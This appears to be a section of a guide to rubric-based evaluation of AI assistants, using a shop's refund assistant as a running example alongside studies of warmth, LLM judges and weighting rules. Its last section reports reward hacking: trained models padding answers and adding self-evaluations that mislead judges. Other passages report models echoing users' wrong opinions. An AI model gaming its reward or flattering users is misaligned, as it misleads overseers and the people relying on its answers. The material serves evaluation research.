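The comparison with the cold models partly answers whether training of any kind on those conversations caused the errors. If it had, the cold models should also have made more errors, and on the whole they didn't. For two of the three models, the warm and cold training used identical settings. The GPT-4o comparison is weaker because the cold version used a lower learning rate, so it probably changed less from the original.

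The cold models don't show how much of the 7.4-point drop comes from warmth, because a direct, concise style may improve accuracy. Suppose training on the conversations lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points and the direct style raises it by 5. The cold model's accuracy would not change, and warmth would account for only about 2 of the 7.4 points the warm model lost. Separating the effect of the training from the effect of the style would require a model trained on the original replies with the same settings.

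Shi and colleagues trained such a version, but they used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, which could cause more forgetting. Only one of their models also appears in the *Nature* study. They used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim's team had models answer freely. Their result shows that training on such conversations can do serious harm without any added warmth, but not that this happened in the earlier experiments.

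Instructions provide a cleaner test because they change a model's tone without training. Ibrahim's team found similar but smaller and less consistent losses when they told models to be warm. When Shi's team gave Llama 3.1 8B the warm instruction instead of a plain one, its score also fell, from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. On GSM8K it rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer instruction helped the model organise its work. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1 point on TruthfulQA and 2 on MedQA.

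Making a model warmer can lower its accuracy, but the amount depends on the model and the task, and nobody has measured it well for the strongest current models. A shop that changes its assistant's tone should run the accuracy checklist again and include messages from customers who are upset or misunderstand the policy. The shop may also not need much warmth, because a politeness cut-off at "neither courteous nor rude" doesn't require the assistant to validate anyone's feelings.

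### When each reply is better at something

Some comparisons need no trade-off. One reply Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The dominated reply cannot come out ahead under any set of positive weights.

None of the refund assistant's four replies dominates another. Reply 3 is more accurate than reply 1 but less polite, reply 4 is more polite than reply 2 but less consistent, and the other four pairs conflict in similar ways. If the developer could raise reply 2's politeness to 0.95 without changing its other scores, the new reply would dominate all four. It is worth looking for such a reply before arguing about weights.

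When no such reply exists, the scores alone don't determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Reply A says to walk or take the bus and compares the two, including the cost. Reply B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
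| Mentions cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with weighting 1, and B wins by the same margin with weighting 2. The rubric permits both weightings, so a judge that names a winner has added a preference that isn't in the rubric, even if it scored every criterion perfectly.

The refund replies do the same thing, since reply 3 beats reply 2 with equal weights and loses to it with the shop's.

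### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to find out how often judges do this. It contains 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. A program can check each answer exactly on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs, each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion.

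In the main test, the prompt listed which answer was ahead on each criterion, so the judges didn't have to read the answers. They were instructed to call every conflict "underdetermined" and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

Six open-weight judges, answering without a reasoning step, still chose a winner in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the conflicts. All six gave the right verdict on every pair where one answer dominated or the two were equal, so general confusion doesn't explain these choices.

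Some of these choices depended only on the order of the answers. When the team swapped the two answers, GLM-4-9B picked the same position again in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. But across the six judges, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap, and all of them favoured the answer that was ahead on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned majority rule.

Majority voting across the three criteria would serve the shop badly. It would pick reply 1, which beats reply 3 on politeness and consistency but loses on accuracy because it is factually wrong.

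Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three judges with reasoning turned on judged every possible combination of results on the five criteria, and named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. They also got all the easy cases right, so they weren't simply calling everything undecided. All three were open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and there is little reason to expect stronger models to do worse.

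But better reasoning can't determine which answer should win when nobody has stated a preference between the criteria. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger judge, read the actual answers in 200 of the conflicts, seeing each pair in both orders. When the prompt included the rule for trade-offs, it never named a winner. Without the rule, it named one in 176 of 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it didn't mention the assumption it had used. The prompt's required output format also changed, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone reading those 119 verdicts couldn't tell that a different, equally permissible assumption would have reversed them.

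Reasoning also doesn't ensure that a judge's scores show the same conflict that people find. The team took 23 pairs of chatbot responses on which four human raters had all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Even with the rule in its prompt, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, it applied the rule correctly to criterion scores that differed from the raters'.

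### Declaring the trade-off

Pan and colleagues propose three separate steps. The evaluator first releases only the verdicts that hold under every weighting the rubric allows. To settle more cases, someone has to add a preference and write it down. The evaluator then compares the resulting verdicts with the judgment of the people the system is supposed to reflect.

The added preference doesn't have to be an exact set of weights. Reply 2 is 0.25 lower than reply 3 on politeness and 0.10 higher on both accuracy and consistency. If politeness has weight w, the other two share 1 − w, and reply 2's lead is

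0.10 × (1 − w) − 0.25 × w = 0.10 − 0.35w

This is positive whenever w is below about 0.29. The shop can settle the comparison by limiting politeness to at most a quarter of the total weight, without choosing an exact value.

The team tested declared limits on the criteria's weights using HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons between chatbots on four criteria. Strict Pareto dominance decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Requiring each weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40 raised this to 80.5%, because a response that was ahead on three criteria could now beat one that was ahead on the fourth. The newly decided comparisons were less reliable, contradicting the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for those decided by dominance.

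The high share that dominance settled is encouraging, but may partly reflect the halo effect, since the same people scored all four criteria. It also doesn't indicate the share of hard cases, like the four refund replies, that a shop will argue about.

A sound rule can also give a verdict that the person disagrees with. In MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of responses, the team applied strict Pareto dominance to each person's own criterion scores. The result contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the team instead used the average scores of the other three people, the rate rose to 28.8%. None of these comparisons needed a trade-off, so the choice of whose scores to use made a very large difference before anyone had to choose a weight. A shop should decide whether it is scoring for its customers, managers or lawyers before it debates the rule.

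### Four ways to settle a conflict

The shop sets cut-offs for politeness and consistency and picks the most accurate reply that meets both. With cut-offs of 0.50 for politeness and 0.70 for consistency, reply 2 wins. This method is easy to explain and stops a rude reply from winning on accuracy alone. But a small change in a cut-off can change the winner. If the politeness cut-off were 0.60, reply 3 would win.

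Pan and colleagues found this sensitivity when they used the same approach to choose between decision rules. They wanted the rule that decided the most comparisons, provided that a cautious upper estimate of its error rate was no more than 2.5%. One rule decided 88.7% of comparisons but failed because its estimate was 2.58%. The best rule that passed decided 80.8%. The rejected rule would have passed under a different standard correction for testing several rules at once, and its error rate on later data was 1.9%.

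With a **declared priority order**, the shop compares replies on accuracy first, uses consistency to break ties, and uses politeness if they are still tied. Replies 2 and 4 tie at 0.95 for accuracy, and reply 2 wins on consistency. This method works poorly on a fine scale because ties are rare. An insulting reply that meets all 20 checklist points would beat a courteous one that meets 19. A priority order works best after the minimums have removed unacceptable replies, or with scores in broad bands.

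A developer can also tell the assistant itself which criteria take priority. Shi and colleagues tested an "Accuracy First" instruction to put factual correctness before a supportive tone and not to agree with wrong claims. The table compares it with a plain instruction and with the instruction to be warm everywhere.

| Model and instruction | TruthfulQA | MASK honesty | Empathy, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
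| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 82% | 12% | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, warm everywhere | 81% | 44% | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 85% | 66% | 3.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 74% | 50% | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, warm everywhere | 58% | 38% | 4.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy first | 80% | 85% | 3.78 |

With this instruction, both models lost most of the extra empathy but were more accurate than with the plain one. On a separate test of agreement with the user, GPT-4o-mini still echoed the user's stated opinion 89% of the time and Llama 77%. These are old or small models, but this instruction takes almost no effort to try.

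An evaluator can report each score separately, without a total, and let readers weigh them. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) does this for a set of measures of how well a model follows a particular rulebook, such as a financial regulation or a company's own specification. One measure is the share of obligations the model meets, and another is how far that share falls when users press the model to break the rules. GPT-4o's compliance fell by 0.21 under pressure, while two Claude models' compliance hardly changed, and a total would have hidden the source of GPT-4o's weakness.

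Rhodes and Singer use weights within the first figure, where the rulebook supplies them. An obligation with "must" counts for more than one with "should". No rulebook specifies how to weight resistance to pressure against ordinary compliance, so they decline to combine the two. They write that their refusal is "about authority, not arithmetic". A company buying a model has that authority and can set weights for its own purposes.

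They also tried 10,000 random weightings, and the ranking of the models never changed. That is reassuring for these models, but it means their scores hardly conflicted, so the result doesn't show that weights are harmless when scores do conflict. The profile is also incomplete, because the paper defines four measures but reports full results for only two.

A profile suits decisions made a few times a year, such as which model to buy or whether to release a new version, but not a decision about whether to send a reply to a customer in the next two seconds.

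**Referral to a person.** Staff can decide the conflicts that the declared rules leave open. In HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues took a rule that decided nearly every comparison and set aside for review the verdicts that the narrower weight limits didn't support. These were 8.3% of the rule's verdicts but contained 54% of its errors about which response the person preferred, so a conflict between scores is a useful warning sign. But sorting the comparisons by how close the combined scores were found the same number of errors once conflicts were also put first. The study counted errors sent for review, not errors that reviewers corrected, and two members of staff may settle the same conflict differently.

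The refund assistant needs more than one of these methods. It can send the most accurate reply among those that meet the minimums, staff can take the cases where no reply does, and managers can look at the three separate scores before a release.

### When the combined score becomes a training target

Developers use rubric scores to train models as well as to measure them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Training then widens any gap between the score and what people want, because it favours whatever earns points most easily.

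The judge's mistakes are one source of easy points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which models learned to add long evaluations of their own answers, which misled the judge. To measure how such errors build up, Mahmoud's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly marked as met and had three stronger judges mark them too.

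With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new medical credits that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. This is another reason to have each criterion test exactly one thing, as recommended in "Writing the criteria and choosing a scale for each".

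Even strong judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics' contents were the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in an answer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A model can earn that 90% by writing more, and some of what it adds will be wrong. The evidence is a correlation, and the team trained each version only once.

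*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. The paper describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with a summed rubric score as the reward. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics of the same kind, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by doctors, about whether the answer suited the patient. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in the text.

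The study then changed how the points combined. ("Coverage" is the score on rubrics of the kind used in training.)

| Reward | Suits the patient | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
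| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a veto | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss. With the criteria grouped, a model that names the right test but misses the diagnosis no longer gets credit for the test. Changing the weights and shortening the answers didn't help much.

A veto works like a gate inside one group. For example, a group earns nothing if the answer delays urgent care, whatever else the answer contains. Before any training, the researchers added a needless high-risk test to the model's answers. The summed score rose by 0.3 points, while the score with vetoes fell by 5.8. In training, though, removing the vetoes lowered the result only from 36.8 to 34.5, about the size of the variation between runs. Vetoes plausibly help in training, but the evidence is weak.

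None of these rewards brought the measure back to 54.1. They still add the groups' scores together, so the model could still earn a higher reward by writing more. The effect also depends on the subject. Training on a summed score lowered the equivalent measure in science and in general dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

One overall score did as well as the carefully built groups of criteria. Rewarding each criterion separately in training can lead the model to improve mainly on the easiest ones. An evaluator can report the separate scores and use a different rule for the reward.

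The shop's weights would give the refund assistant the same incentive, because one level of politeness counts as much as two correct checklist points, and a friendly phrase is easier to produce than two facts about the policy. Shi and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward centred on empathy. The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. The reward included a rating for accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against. The result comes from a single run with one model.

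*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to catch the problem early. Every 20 training steps, the judge used for training and a stronger judge from another model family score the same replies to new prompts. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the stronger judge's don't, the model is learning to score well with the training judge without giving better replies. But both judges use the same kind of rubric, so this check can miss faults that the rubric leaves out. A shop that trains on its rubric should also keep some criteria out of the reward, and have staff compare replies from before and after training without seeing any scores.
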